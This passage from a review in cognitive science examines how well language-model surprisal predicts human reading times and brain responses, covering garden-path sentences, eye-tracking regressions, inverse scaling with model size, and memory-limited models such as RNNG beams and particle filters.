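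In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey and colleagues work through the MV/RR result in round numbers. Over three words (the disambiguating word and the two after it), readers took more than 300 milliseconds longer in the garden-path sentence than in the control. GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher, and each bit costs readers roughly 2 milliseconds in ordinary sentences:

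4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms

The observed effect is nearly 40 times as large as surprisal predicts. Other papers give different figures for the same experiment. Yoshida and colleagues, for example, write that surprisal predicts only about 1/10 to 1/30 of the slowdown. The fortyfold figure covers only MV/RR sentences, adds all three words together, and uses a rounded rate. Their range comes from the single word where the slowdown peaks. The observed effect there is about 31 times the prediction for MV/RR sentences and 10 times for NP/S sentences.

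The gap remains when very slow readings, which can inflate an average, have less influence. Huang and colleagues reduced their influence by repeating the analysis on the logarithms of the reading times. Their estimates of the effects fell by about half, but the observed effects were still 3 to 27 times the predicted ones, compared with 5 to 31 times before. These ranges cover all the sentence types with a clear effect, including some that are not classic garden paths.

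Surprisal was also a poor predictor of which sentences within a type were hardest. Some NP/Z sentences slowed readers by about 59 milliseconds and others by 258. These differences were mostly real, since sentences that were hard for one half of the participants were also hard for the other half. Surprisal accounted for only about half of the explainable variation among NP/S sentences, and for even less among the other garden paths.

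Another result from the same experiment suggests that reanalysis does not explain all of the slowdown that the models failed to predict. Huang and colleagues included sentences with a plain agreement error, such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately". Readers slowed down by 57 milliseconds after the wrong verb, about seven times as much as the models predicted. No alternative structure would make this sentence grammatical, so successful reanalysis cannot explain the extra time. Part of the shortfall may instead come from the effort of noticing that something is wrong.

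### Giving structure more weight

Readers may still rely on prediction but give structure more weight than language models do. A model is trained to predict exact words, so learning that "microbes" is rare helps it as much as learning that a certain kind of clause is rare. A reader who wants to understand the sentence may find an unexpected clause much more disruptive than an unexpected noun.

Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, tested this idea by separating the two kinds of surprise. They trained LSTMs to predict both the next word and a label for how each word combines with its neighbours. In "The squirrels gathered near the tree", for instance, "gathered" has the label of a verb that needs only a subject. In "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", it has the label of a verb that also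 takes an object. The surprisal of the label measures how unexpected the structure is, whatever the word:

syntactic surprisal = −log P(label of the next word | earlier words)

A reader cannot always tell at once which label a word has, so Arehalli and colleagues averaged over the possible labels. The resulting measure, syntactic surprisal, behaved as they intended. In one filler sentence, "microbes" had high ordinary surprisal but low syntactic surprisal, because it was a rare word in a common position. In "girls trying to save up", "trying" had high surprisal on both measures, because it began an unexpected clause.

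They then estimated a separate rate for each kind of surprisal from the filler sentences. If readers give structure extra weight, each bit of syntactic surprisal should slow them further, and the predicted garden-path effects should grow. The predictions grew only slightly. For MV/RR sentences, adding syntactic surprisal raised the prediction by about 4 milliseconds at the disambiguating word and about 1 millisecond at the next word, where Huang and colleagues' readers slowed down by 202 milliseconds. The result suggests that language models give structure too little weight, but that this explains very little of the gap.

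### When readers can look back

Self-paced reading gives only one time per word, so an average slowdown could combine many small delays with a few long ones, or a delay that prediction explains with one that it doesn't. To separate these possibilities, Timkey and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they read Huang and colleagues' sentences. They kept 368 of the 424 participants, excluding those who answered too many questions wrongly or blinked too often at the important words.

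They also used many more models, in case the earlier results depended on the choice of models, and obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates from six model families. Pythia, a family of transformers built for research, supplied 152 of these sets, from eight models of different sizes at nineteen stages of training. Others came from GPT-2, from LSTMs and from recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs), which build an explicit sentence structure as they predict each word. Many of the models differ only in size or amount of training, so the figure of 409 somewhat overstates their variety. But if any existing kind of model could explain the whole effect, they had a good chance of finding it.

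As in the earlier studies, the rate per bit came from the filler sentences, but this time there was a separate rate for each model and eye-movement measure. The table shows the average effects across the three types of garden-path sentence, along with the closest prediction from any model family. Forward reading time covers cases where the eyes moved on, and regressive go-past time, which includes rereading, covers cases where they jumped back.

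| Measure | Word | Effect in readers | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Disambiguating word | 17 ms longer | 12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Forward reading time | Next word | 16 ms longer | 12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Regressions out | Disambiguating word | 92% more | 8% (Pythia) |
| Regressions out | Next word | 102% more | 21% (GPT-2) |
| Regressive go-past time | Disambiguating word | 313 ms longer | 29 ms (RNNG) |
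| Regressive go-past time | Next word | 584 ms longer | 29 ms (an LSTM) |

Surprisal predicted readers' slowdown fairly well when they kept reading forward, but it failed badly when they jumped back. If readers jumped back from the disambiguating word 10% of the time in the control sentences, they would do so about 19% of the time in the garden-path sentences, whereas the best model would predict about 11%. Readers also spent 51 milliseconds longer on a word just before jumping back in the garden-path sentences, while the predicted increase was only 6 milliseconds, so the difficulty had begun before their eyes moved.

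The match in forward reading is less exact than it may look in the table. The 95 per cent interval for the 17-millisecond effect runs from 6 to 27 milliseconds, so quite different predictions would also have been consistent with it. Still, a statistical comparison by Timkey and colleagues gave moderate to strong evidence that surprisal is sufficient to explain the effect on this measure. The models often predicted larger effects for forward reading than for the measures of rereading, the opposite of the pattern in people, so the match is not just a result of forward effects being small.

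MV/RR sentences, which also caused the longest delays in self-paced reading, were the one clear exception. Forward reading time at the word after the disambiguating word rose by 33 milliseconds, three times GPT-2's prediction of 11. Prediction therefore does not fully explain forward reading time, possibly because readers sometimes begin to repair a very misleading sentence without looking back.

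### Relative clauses

The same experiment included difficult sentences that are less obviously misleading. One example is "The bus driver who the kids followed wondered about the location of a hotel", where the driver is the object of "followed". Such object relative clauses are usually harder to read than subject relative clauses, as in "The bus driver who followed the kids wondered about the location of a hotel". A reader can first recognise the object relative clause at the "the" after "who", where a verb would have been more likely.

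Forward reading times were again close to the predictions. Readers spent 17 milliseconds longer on "the" in the object relative clause than on the same word in the other version, and GPT-2 predicted 14 milliseconds. But readers also jumped back from "the" 109 per cent more often, while the highest prediction was 36 per cent. At "kids", they jumped back 154 per cent more often, and the highest prediction was 24 per cent.

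The results for rereading time were less clear. At "kids", regressive go-past time rose by 102 milliseconds, much less than in the garden-path sentences, and the estimate was so uncertain that it was compatible with one model's prediction of 37 milliseconds. At "the", all the models predicted a change in the wrong direction. At "followed", readers jumped back slightly less often in the object relative clause. The models' predictions were compatible with this decrease, but so was a prediction from word length, frequency and position alone, so the decrease is not evidence for surprisal. The split between forward reading and jumping back therefore also occurs outside classic garden paths, although long periods of rereading are mostly confined to them.

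### Would a curve fit better than a straight line?

All these predictions assume that reading time increases linearly with surprisal. Timkey and colleagues tested whether any increasing curve could close the gap, without choosing a particular one.

They sorted the disambiguating words in the garden-path sentences into four groups by their surprisal under GPT-2. They matched each group with words from the filler sentences that had surprisals in the same range and appeared at about the same position in the sentence. Any rule that converts surprisal into reading time, whether linear or nonlinear, has to predict about the same time for both sets of words.

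When a word had a surprisal between 12 and 15 bits and readers jumped back from the word after it, their go-past time at that next word averaged 802 milliseconds in the filler sentences but 1,840 in the garden-path sentences. A curve relating surprisal to go-past time that fitted the fillers would underestimate the garden-path times by more than a second, and one that fitted the garden-path times would badly overestimate the fillers. The same problem appeared throughout the range of surprisals and for the other measures of rereading, and differences in word length and frequency did not account for it.

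A second calculation shows how improbable the words would have to be for a straight line to work. Timkey and colleagues chose assumptions that favour surprisal. They took the highest plausible rate for regressive go-past time from any model, 12.4 milliseconds per bit. The highest surprisal that the same model gave to any word in the test sentences was 25 bits. They then supposed that the disambiguating word had this surprisal in the garden-path sentence and was completely predictable, with a surprisal of zero, in the control:

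25 bits × 12.4 ms per bit = 310 ms

The observed effect at the next word was 584 milliseconds. The paper gives the lower end of its 95 per cent interval as 441 milliseconds in one place and 419 in another, but 310 milliseconds is well below both. An effect of 584 milliseconds would require a difference of about 47 bits, so the word would have to be roughly 140 trillion times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in the control.

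Both arguments depend on the models' probabilities. They show that no reasonable conversion from a model's surprisal to rereading time can work for both easy and hard sentences. But readers could still give the disambiguating word a far lower probability than any of the models do. In that case, a garden-path word and a filler word with the same surprisal for GPT-2 would not be equally surprising to a reader.

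### What each view can claim

Timkey and colleagues reply that if the models' probabilities were so different from readers', the models' predictions should not match forward reading times either. This is a serious problem for Oh and Linzen's view that models fail because they predict too well. If a model gives "deserves" too high a probability in "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation", it should predict times that are too short for every kind of reading at that word, but its predictions for forward reading are about right.

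The reply is not conclusive, because readers' eye movements determine which occasions count as forward reading. Suppose a reader usually still has the correct structure in mind on reaching "deserves" but has sometimes lost it. When the reader still has it, the word is only moderately surprising and the eyes move on. When it is gone, nothing the reader has in mind fits the word, and the eyes jump back. A model that gives the word one fixed probability could account for the first case but not the second at all. Timkey and colleagues themselves mention theories of this sort, in which unlikely structures drop out of a limited memory.

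Such a theory would partly satisfy Oh and Linzen, since a memory limit would cause the failure. It would also require something beyond prediction, because a reader who has lost the right structure must find it again. So far, limiting a model's memory has not been enough. In the eye-tracking study, models that lose information about earlier words predicted rereading no better than the others. Restricting how many structures an RNNG keeps open enlarges the predicted effects, but they remain smaller than the human ones. Yoshida and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on reading times can produce surprisals that fit garden-path effects, but they used self-paced reading times, which do not separate forward reading from rereading. Using larger models does not help either, because they predict smaller garden-path effects.

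People who expect models and humans to share some internal structure can cite the match in forward reading time. Nobody trained GPT-2 on eye movements, yet a rate estimated from ordinary sentences predicted how much longer readers would look at a word that overturned their understanding of the sentence. The significance of this match depends on what forward reading time measures. In E-Z Reader, an influential model of eye movements, it mainly reflects how long the reader takes to recognise the word, and fitting the word into the sentence affects the eyes only when it goes wrong. If so, the match shows that models and readers have similar expectations about words, but it is little evidence of how either builds a sentence. Timkey and colleagues leave open the possibility that forward reading time also includes the effort of fitting the word in successfully, in which case the match could tell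 us more about sentence building.

Supporters of shared structure can also point to a well-known study of brain recordings, in which language models' internal states accounted for nearly all of the explainable variation. Huang and colleagues give several reasons why that result looks so much better than theirs. The brain studies mostly used simple sentences, like the fillers in the reading experiments. They also fitted a separate weight to each of the many numbers in a model's internal state, whereas the reading studies fitted only a few rates for surprisal. Such a flexible method can get surprisingly good results even from an untrained network, or from one trained to translate English into German. Finally, the brain studies tested their fits on the same kind of sentences they had used to make them. These differences make the brain results weaker evidence that models and people process difficult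 sentences in the same way, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

The eye-tracking results best support the sceptics who think that models and people solve the same problem by different steps. The models match readers on one measure of difficulty but differ by a factor of ten or more on another, and they should match on both if prediction were the whole process. The long delays also occur only some of the time, as expected if a separate process starts when ordinary reading fails. Timkey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that recorded eye movements and brain activity together while people read sentences with an anomalous ending. The anomaly always produced the N400, a brain response sensitive to how predictable a word is. It also produced a large P600, but only when readers jumped back. The P600 is a later response that researchers have linked to detecting errors and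 to difficulty fitting a word into its context.

Even so, the evidence for a second process is stronger than for any particular account of it. Readers may jump back because two interpretations conflict, because they cannot retrieve the right earlier word from memory, or because none of the sentence structures they have kept in mind fits the new word. Extra time also does not always lead to a successful repair. After MV/RR sentences in the self-paced experiment, only 44 per cent of answers to questions like "Did the girl feed the lamb?" were correct, compared with 78 per cent after the controls.

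Theories of reanalysis have not yet predicted the part of the slowdown that surprisal misses either. Arehalli and colleagues point out that most of these theories make no numerical predictions, which makes it hard to treat surprisal's failure as evidence for them. Vrazitulis, McCurdy and Vasishth, in *Surprisal Outperforms Other Automatically Computable Predictive Metrics*, tested five alternatives to ordinary surprisal on Huang and colleagues' reading times. Most were based on memory, such as how far apart related words are or how easily a reader could confuse them. To three of the five, they added a simple measure of reanalysis, which counts how many links between words a parsing program changes when it reaches the critical word. None of the alternatives consistently did better than surprisal, and where surprisal underestimated the effects, most of them tended to do even worse.

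## Why better predictors fit human readers less well

Garden-path sentences are rare in newspapers and novels, and surprisal predicts reading times fairly well in ordinary text. For some years, models that predicted words more accurately also generally predicted reading times more accurately. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension Behavior* (Wilcox et al., 2020) found this pattern across more than two dozen models. But from about 2022, studies of larger transformers found that the fit to reading times improves with a model's accuracy only up to a point and then declines, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling.

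### How researchers measure fit

Researchers measure fit by comparing two regressions. The baseline regression predicts reading times without using the context, usually from each word's length, overall frequency and position in the sentence. The second regression adds the model's surprisal for the word. Each regression makes the observed reading times more or less probable, and the logarithm of that probability is its log-likelihood. The fit of the model's surprisals is the difference between the two:

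gain = log-likelihood(baseline + surprisal) − log-likelihood(baseline)

Details vary between studies. For example, *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) adds the length, frequency and reading time of the previous word to the baseline to allow for spillover. It also calculates the gain on reading times not used to fit the regressions.

This test is more lenient than the one for garden-path sentences because the regression estimates a separate number of milliseconds per bit for each model. If a model's surprisals were all half as large as they should be, the regression would double the rate and the fit would be just as good. A model fits worse only if differences in surprisal between words match differences in reading time less closely.

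### The turning point

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, studied seventeen models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The reading times came from a self-paced reading study of 181 people who read ten stories and an eye-tracking study of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. On both sets of data, the smallest model in each family gave the largest gain in predicting reading times, and the gain shrank as the models grew.

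Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible for the decline and found mainly proper names, followed by other nouns and adjectives. Readers spent longer on these words than the regressions predicted, and the error grew with model size. For instance, a language model can easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis", but earlier experiments had found that people take longer over names than over common nouns such as "singer". The largest models' average surprisal for such words was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models'.

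The low surprisals also caused errors on other words. They raised the regression's estimate of how many milliseconds of reading time each bit of surprisal adds. The predicted reading times were therefore too long for words like "could" and "and", which have about the same surprisal in large and small models.

More training has a similar effect to more parameters. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, compared the same models at different stages of training. Most fitted reading times best after around two billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 300 billion used to train the Pythia models.

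In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced both effects to rare words. They sorted the words in four sets of reading data into five groups by frequency, and the decline in fit was steepest in the rarest group. Up to about two billion tokens of training, Pythia models of all sizes had similar surprisals. They learned to predict common words first and then rarer ones, which at first made their surprisals fit the reading times of rare words better. After that point, the models kept getting better at predicting rare words, especially the larger ones, and the errors in predicted reading times grew again.

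Much of the text in these reading experiments is available online, so the models might have memorised it. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, tested this by training three new models on about 21 billion tokens of text that never shared more than eleven tokens in a row with any test passage. The larger models still fitted worse on all five sets of reading data. When the models were also trained on the test passages, fit declined more steeply with model size. Memorisation can therefore exaggerate the effect, but is not needed to produce it.

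### Do readers use simpler statistics?

Readers' eyes may respond to simpler patterns than the ones large models learn. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect n-gram statistics. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in a large collection of text. A bigram model (n = 2) uses only the previous word, so its probability for "Tupelo" after "of" is the share of occurrences of "of" that are followed by "Tupelo". A unigram model ignores the context and uses the word's frequency.

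Michaelov and Levy's main theoretical reason is that the eyes must often move on before the reader has fully understood the context. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to start preparing each eye movement more than 100 milliseconds in advance. Michaelov and Levy calculate that the brain must start preparing to leave a word within about 450 milliseconds of the eyes' landing on the word before it. At that point the N400 response to the earlier word is still under way, and the later responses that researchers associate with fitting that word into the sentence have not begun.

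To test the proposal, they first compared n-gram surprisals with the eye movements of 470 people reading 55 short passages. Unigram and bigram surprisals generally correlated most strongly with reading times, and each further word of context weakened the correlation. Unigram and bigram surprisals did not fit worse when the word counts came from larger collections of text.

They then followed three families of neural models through training. For each saved version, they calculated how closely its surprisals matched n-gram surprisals and how closely they matched reading times. The two measures rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.97 or higher in every family for bigrams and first-pass reading time, both for the short passages and for a novel.

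The correlation shows only that the two curves have nearly the same shape over training, not that bigrams explain 97 per cent of reading time. Anything else that peaks at around two billion tokens would match them too. A model at that stage resembles a bigram model, but it also has yet to learn many rare names and facts, so the result cannot show whether readers use simpler statistics than large models or just know less. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that n-grams are the whole explanation. They accept that more distant words affect reading and note that the best neural models fit slightly better than n-grams.

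### Exceptions

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, found that the decline depends on what people read. They trained five models of 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese, and measured how well the models fit eye-tracking data from people reading a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. The table shows the average gain for total reading time over the later part of training.

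| Text | Readers | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 30 | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 98 | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 39 | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the gain depends on the number of reading times. For the novel, larger models fitted better throughout. For the news reports, the fit was best at 160 million parameters, and for the encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model did far worse than the smallest. But every gain is positive, so surprisal helped to predict reading times even where larger models fitted worse.

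The gains are also small for any single reading time. The largest gain for the news reports, 508 over nearly 196,000 reading times, makes each observed time only about 0.3 per cent more probable on average. How long a person looks at a word depends on much more than how predictable it is.

The novel is a problem for the n-gram proposal too. Versions of the models that were more like bigram or trigram models correlated better with reading times for the news reports, as Michaelov and Levy would predict, but worse for the novel. The largest model's resemblance to trigrams fell equally far from its peak in both cases, but its fit dropped by 24 to 41 per cent for the news reports, depending on the eye-tracking measure, and by only 1 to 3 per cent for the novel. Becoming less like an n-gram model is therefore not enough to make the fit decline. However, the n-gram statistics came from Wikipedia,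 which may be a poor guide to the language of a detective novel.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that genre may matter, though they tested only one work of fiction, a translation of Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. Genre can't be the whole explanation, because larger models fit worse when people read the same novel in English. Oh and colleagues used the English version as one of five texts for testing their new models, which were similar in size to the smaller Chinese ones. The difference may come from the language, the writing system, the translation or the readers.

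The decline also depends on what researchers measure, but it extends beyond reading times. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used brain scans of 78 people listening to stories. Across seventeen models, surprisals from larger models fitted activity in the brain's language areas less well. They found the same trend in a smaller set of scans from people reading short passages, but it was no longer statistically significant when they averaged responses across participants.

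The N400 shows the opposite trend. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) compared Pythia surprisals with N400 data from nine studies and reading times from four. During the first two billion tokens of training, the fit to reading times improved, while the fit to the N400 stayed poor. After that, larger models and longer training worsened the fit to reading times and improved the fit to the N400. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading time depends more on surface statistics, and the N400 more on meaning.

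Some of the difference may come from the materials, since the N400 studies mostly used sentences written for experiments and the reading times mostly came from continuous text. But larger models also seem more human-like in the cloze task, where people complete a fragment. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) found that larger models' predictions are closer in meaning to people's answers, although even the best models give those answers too little probability.

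### Knowledge that readers lack

Oh and Linzen suggest two main causes for the decline. One is the models' long-term memory for their training text. A typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12, while a model such as Llama 3 trains on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Fit peaks at two billion tokens, only about 20 times the child's total, and the gap is smaller for adult readers, who have experienced more words than a 12-year-old.

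Their example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which continues with "Tupelo". Many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it, so the word is hard for them to predict. The fact probably appears many times in a large model's training data, and models can memorise some passages after only a few exposures. The same applies to idioms from unfamiliar dialects and to famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which most people recognise but cannot recite.

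A reader who doesn't know that the answer is "Tupelo" still expects a city, so any plausible city name should be fairly easy to read. Training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to the word that comes next, which encourages it to favour "Tupelo" over other cities. Oh and Linzen therefore hypothesize that models spread their probability less widely than people do.

The errors on names and rare words fit this explanation, but they come from correlations in ordinary text, where researchers did not control what readers knew. *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times* (Škrjanec and Demberg, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, because it compared readers with different specialist backgrounds. According to Oh and Linzen's summary, some extra training on biology or physics textbooks helped models predict the reading times of experts in those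 subjects, but too much made the predictions worse. This is what we would expect if the models first became as good as the experts at predicting the text, and then better.

### Recall of earlier text

The other proposed cause is short-term memory for earlier words of the same text. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) reports an experiment in which 100 people read passages of 40 to 100 words, each shown two to four times in a row. The words appeared one at a time, and participants occasionally had to guess the next one, knowing that the text would repeat.

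On the first presentation of one passage, people and GPT-2 largely predicted the same words correctly, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little with each repetition, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after one presentation.

Vaidya and colleagues linked this recall to induction heads, parts of the network that look for earlier occurrences of the current word and give extra weight to whatever came next. For example, one passage contains the phrase "waiting for the light to change". When "light" comes up again, an induction head finds the first "light" and makes "to" more probable. This attention pattern appeared abruptly in the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers. When the researchers altered that layer to favour recent words, the model's guesses on repeated text became more like people's.

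Few ordinary texts repeat whole passages, but names recur often. Better recall would lower the model's surprisal for names, the kind of words on which large models fit human readers worst.

Recall cannot be the only cause, though. In their study of rare words, Oh and colleagues limited Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. The larger models lost more accuracy as the context shrank, so they had been making more use of distant words. But even with nine tokens, they predicted rare words better than smaller models did, so they must also have stored stronger associations between nearby words in long-term memory. Making a model forget can also worsen its fit to reading times, as Thamma and Heilbron (2025) found with one human-like form of forgetting in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*.

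### A different process, or the same one with more knowledge?

The decline in fit has two possible explanations. Readers and models may predict words in much the same way, with models drawing on more knowledge. Or reading times may depend on a quicker, shallower kind of prediction that ignores much of what the reader knows. Either way, a model that learns more facts would fit reading times worse.

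Larger models predict the N400 better, even though they predict reading times less well. This counts against the idea that readers' lack of knowledge explains the whole misfit, because larger models should then predict the N400 less well too. The result suggests that people have some of the knowledge these models encode, but that it becomes available too late, or has too little influence, to affect how long their eyes stay on a word.

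Results from inside the models support a similar conclusion. A transformer normally makes its prediction after its last layer, but researchers can also estimate what it would have predicted at an earlier one. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) used such estimates and found that surprisals from the middle layers of large models often fit human data better than those from the final layer. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) found that fast measures such as first-pass reading time matched the earlier layers best, while slower ones such as the N400 matched later layers. A large model may therefore still compute something close to a reader's first expectations, then refine it further than the reader does before their eyes move on. However, *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that the 2025 study chose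 the best layer separately for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. This favours large models, which usually have more layers to choose from.

Oh and Linzen propose an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would record reading times for sentences about real people and places, then ask each participant which facts they already knew. Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/2, as does a reader who knows where Elvis was born, while a reader who does not know gives it 1/4,096. The surprisals are 1 bit and 12 bits. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, the rate van Schijndel and Linzen estimated for self-paced reading, the second reader should take about 22 milliseconds longer.

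If readers and models differ only in knowledge, knowing a fact should affect first-pass reading time, and the large model's surprisals should fit well wherever the reader knew the fact. If eye movements depend mostly on simple statistics, knowing the fact should make little difference to first-pass reading time, though it might still reduce the N400. Comparing known and unknown facts within each person would keep differences in general reading speed from distorting the result. An effect of 22 milliseconds is small, so the experiment would need many readers and many facts.

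Oh and Linzen suggest a similar test for short-term memory, using texts that require the reader to remember a list or a character's name. Researchers would vary the length of the list and the amount of text before the name returns. If forgetting causes the mismatch, the model should underestimate reading times more as the gap gets longer.

Even if both tests supported the memory explanation, the two kinds of memory would have different implications. Extra knowledge could be only a difference in quantity, since a reader who had studied Elvis's life would also predict "Tupelo". The copying that Vaidya and colleagues found looks more like a difference in method, because people who had just read a passage and knew it would repeat still could not reproduce it as GPT-2 did.

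## Can a language model be altered to match human readers?

Oh and Linzen attribute much of the mismatch between models and readers to memory. If they are right, a model with more human-like memory limits should predict reading times better, and the same limits should work for both newspaper text and garden-path sentences. Researchers have tried restricting how many sentence structures a model keeps open and making it forget earlier words. Restricting the structures enlarges the predicted garden-path effects, but they remain far too small. Making the model forget words has had mixed results even on ordinary text. Training a model directly on people's reading times works much better, but that success is harder to interpret.

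### Keeping fewer structures open

Oh and Linzen suggest that garden-path sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" may be too easy for models because models can keep the correct structure open alongside the misleading one. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* by Timkey and colleagues tested this explanation.

GPT-2 was unsuitable for the test, because any sentence structures it represents are implicit in its vectors, and nobody can easily count them or remove one. Timkey and colleagues used recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs) instead. At each step, an RNNG opens a phrase, closes a phrase or produces the next word, and the probability it gives to that word depends on the structure it has built so far. To get an overall probability, one has to average over the possible structures and give each a weight equal to its own probability:

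P(next word | earlier words) = Σ P(next word | s, earlier words) × P(s | earlier words)

The sum runs over every structure s that fits the earlier words. Even a short sentence usually has too many of these to list, so a procedure called beam search keeps only the most probable ones after each word. A beam width of 1 means it keeps one structure, like a reader who commits to a single interpretation, while a width of 1,000 comes close to keeping every possible structure.

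Suppose the correct structure has a probability of 1/32 just before "remained", and the word has a probability of 1/32 given that structure but only 1/16,384 given the wrong one. The word's average probability, weighted by the probability of each structure, is then about 1/1,000, or 10 bits of surprisal, and nearly all of it comes from the correct structure. If a narrow beam drops the correct structure, the surprisal rises to 14 bits.

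Timkey and colleagues trained 20 RNNGs and ran each at twelve beam widths from 1 to 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects were largest at widths between about 2 and 10, which supports the idea that models track too many possible structures at once. The effects were smallest at a width of 1 because, with only one structure, the models often had a poor analysis of the control sentence too, so "remained" was about equally surprising in both versions. At every width, the predicted slowdown was far smaller than the human one.

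To find the largest effect that losing the correct structure could have, Timkey and colleagues calculated surprisal from the wrong reading alone. They sorted the 1,000 structures from the widest beam by hand and used only those in which the girl feeds the lamb. The predicted effects were still much too small. The main problem is therefore that the models give "remained" too much probability even within the wrong structure, where it is ungrammatical. In the example above, losing the correct structure adds only 4 bits, or about 8 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds per bit. The 202-millisecond slowdown that Huang and colleagues measured for this type of sentence would require about 100 bits.

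The beam widths that helped with garden-path sentences made the models worse at predicting reading times for ordinary filler sentences. For the fillers, the fit improved as the beam widened, but it improved little beyond a width of about 25. If readers had one fixed limit on the number of structures they can hold, the same width should work best for both kinds of sentence.

A beam always keeps the most probable structures, but readers might lose structures more randomly. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) analysed a model of this kind, the particle filter, in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*. A particle filter represents each reader's beliefs by a fixed number of structures, called particles, some of which may be copies of one another. After each word, it draws a new set at random from the old one, favouring structures that predicted the word well, so a rare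 structure can disappear by chance.

Across many readers, these random losses leave the average probability of the next word unchanged, because some readers lose the correct structure while others gain extra copies of it. But average surprisal rises, because surprisal is logarithmic and a loss in probability raises it more than an equal gain lowers it. Maina-Kilaas and Levy proved this, and showed with approximations and simulations that the rise is greatest for words that contradict the favoured structure, which means that limited memory enlarges garden-path effects.

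In one example, the disambiguating word has a probability of 0.5 in the correct structure and 0.004 in the wrong one. The wrong structure has a probability of 80 per cent in the misleading context and 20 per cent in the comparison context. The garden-path effect is about 2 bits if every structure is kept open, and about 4.2 bits if each reader ends up with a single structure. The difference adds only about 4 milliseconds at the usual rate of reading time per bit. The effect could be much larger if the word had almost no probability in the wrong structure, but this is not the case in the RNNGs.

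The particle filter also yields a prediction that researchers can test without fitting anything to garden-path reading times. A longer ambiguous stretch gives readers more chances to lose the correct structure, so the disambiguating word should become harder to process even if the extra words reveal nothing about the structure. Psychologists call this a digging-in effect. This mechanism would not produce the effect in a reader who kept every structure open. Maina-Kilaas and Levy argue that if careful reading experiments did not find the effect, that would count against models that regularly redraw their structures.

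### Forgetting earlier words

Memory limits could also affect the words themselves. In the theory of lossy-context surprisal, which Futrell, Gibson and Levy proposed, readers predict the next word from an imperfect memory of the earlier ones:

effort(wₜ) ∝ −log P(wₜ | what the reader remembers of w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Michael Hahn and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-2 by randomly erasing earlier words, with a probability based on each word's frequency and position. They chose the erasure rule that made upcoming words most predictable for a fixed amount of memory, without fitting it to reading times. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, reports that the altered model's predictions differed sharply from those of ordinary surprisal and succeeded in three experiments on sentences with nested clauses, like "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the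 malt". This is probably the best evidence so far that models fail to match human readers because they retain too much of the earlier text, since the memory limit was set first and then tested against reading times.

Results on ordinary text are less consistent. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, found that giving models less of the preceding text improved their fit to human reading. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, gave GPT-2 between 1 and 1,023 tokens of context and compared its surprisals with four large sets of English reading times. Up to about 20 tokens, more context often made the fit worse, and the best of these short contexts was about 2 to 4 tokens. Beyond 20 tokens, the fit improved again, and it was usually best at 500 to 1,000. A Spanish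 study, *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), also found a benefit from longer context. The standardised effect of surprisal on reading time was 0.050 with three preceding words and 0.073 with 20.

Kajikawa and colleagues suspected that long contexts help a model predict reading times because readers keep track of the people and things in a text. To test this, they replaced repeated mentions with pronouns in the text they gave GPT-2, which made it harder to tell who was who. The reading times still came from people who had read the original. The advantage of long contexts fell by 20 to 40 per cent, more than it did after a comparison change to the text. A model limited to the last few words therefore lacks information that readers use.

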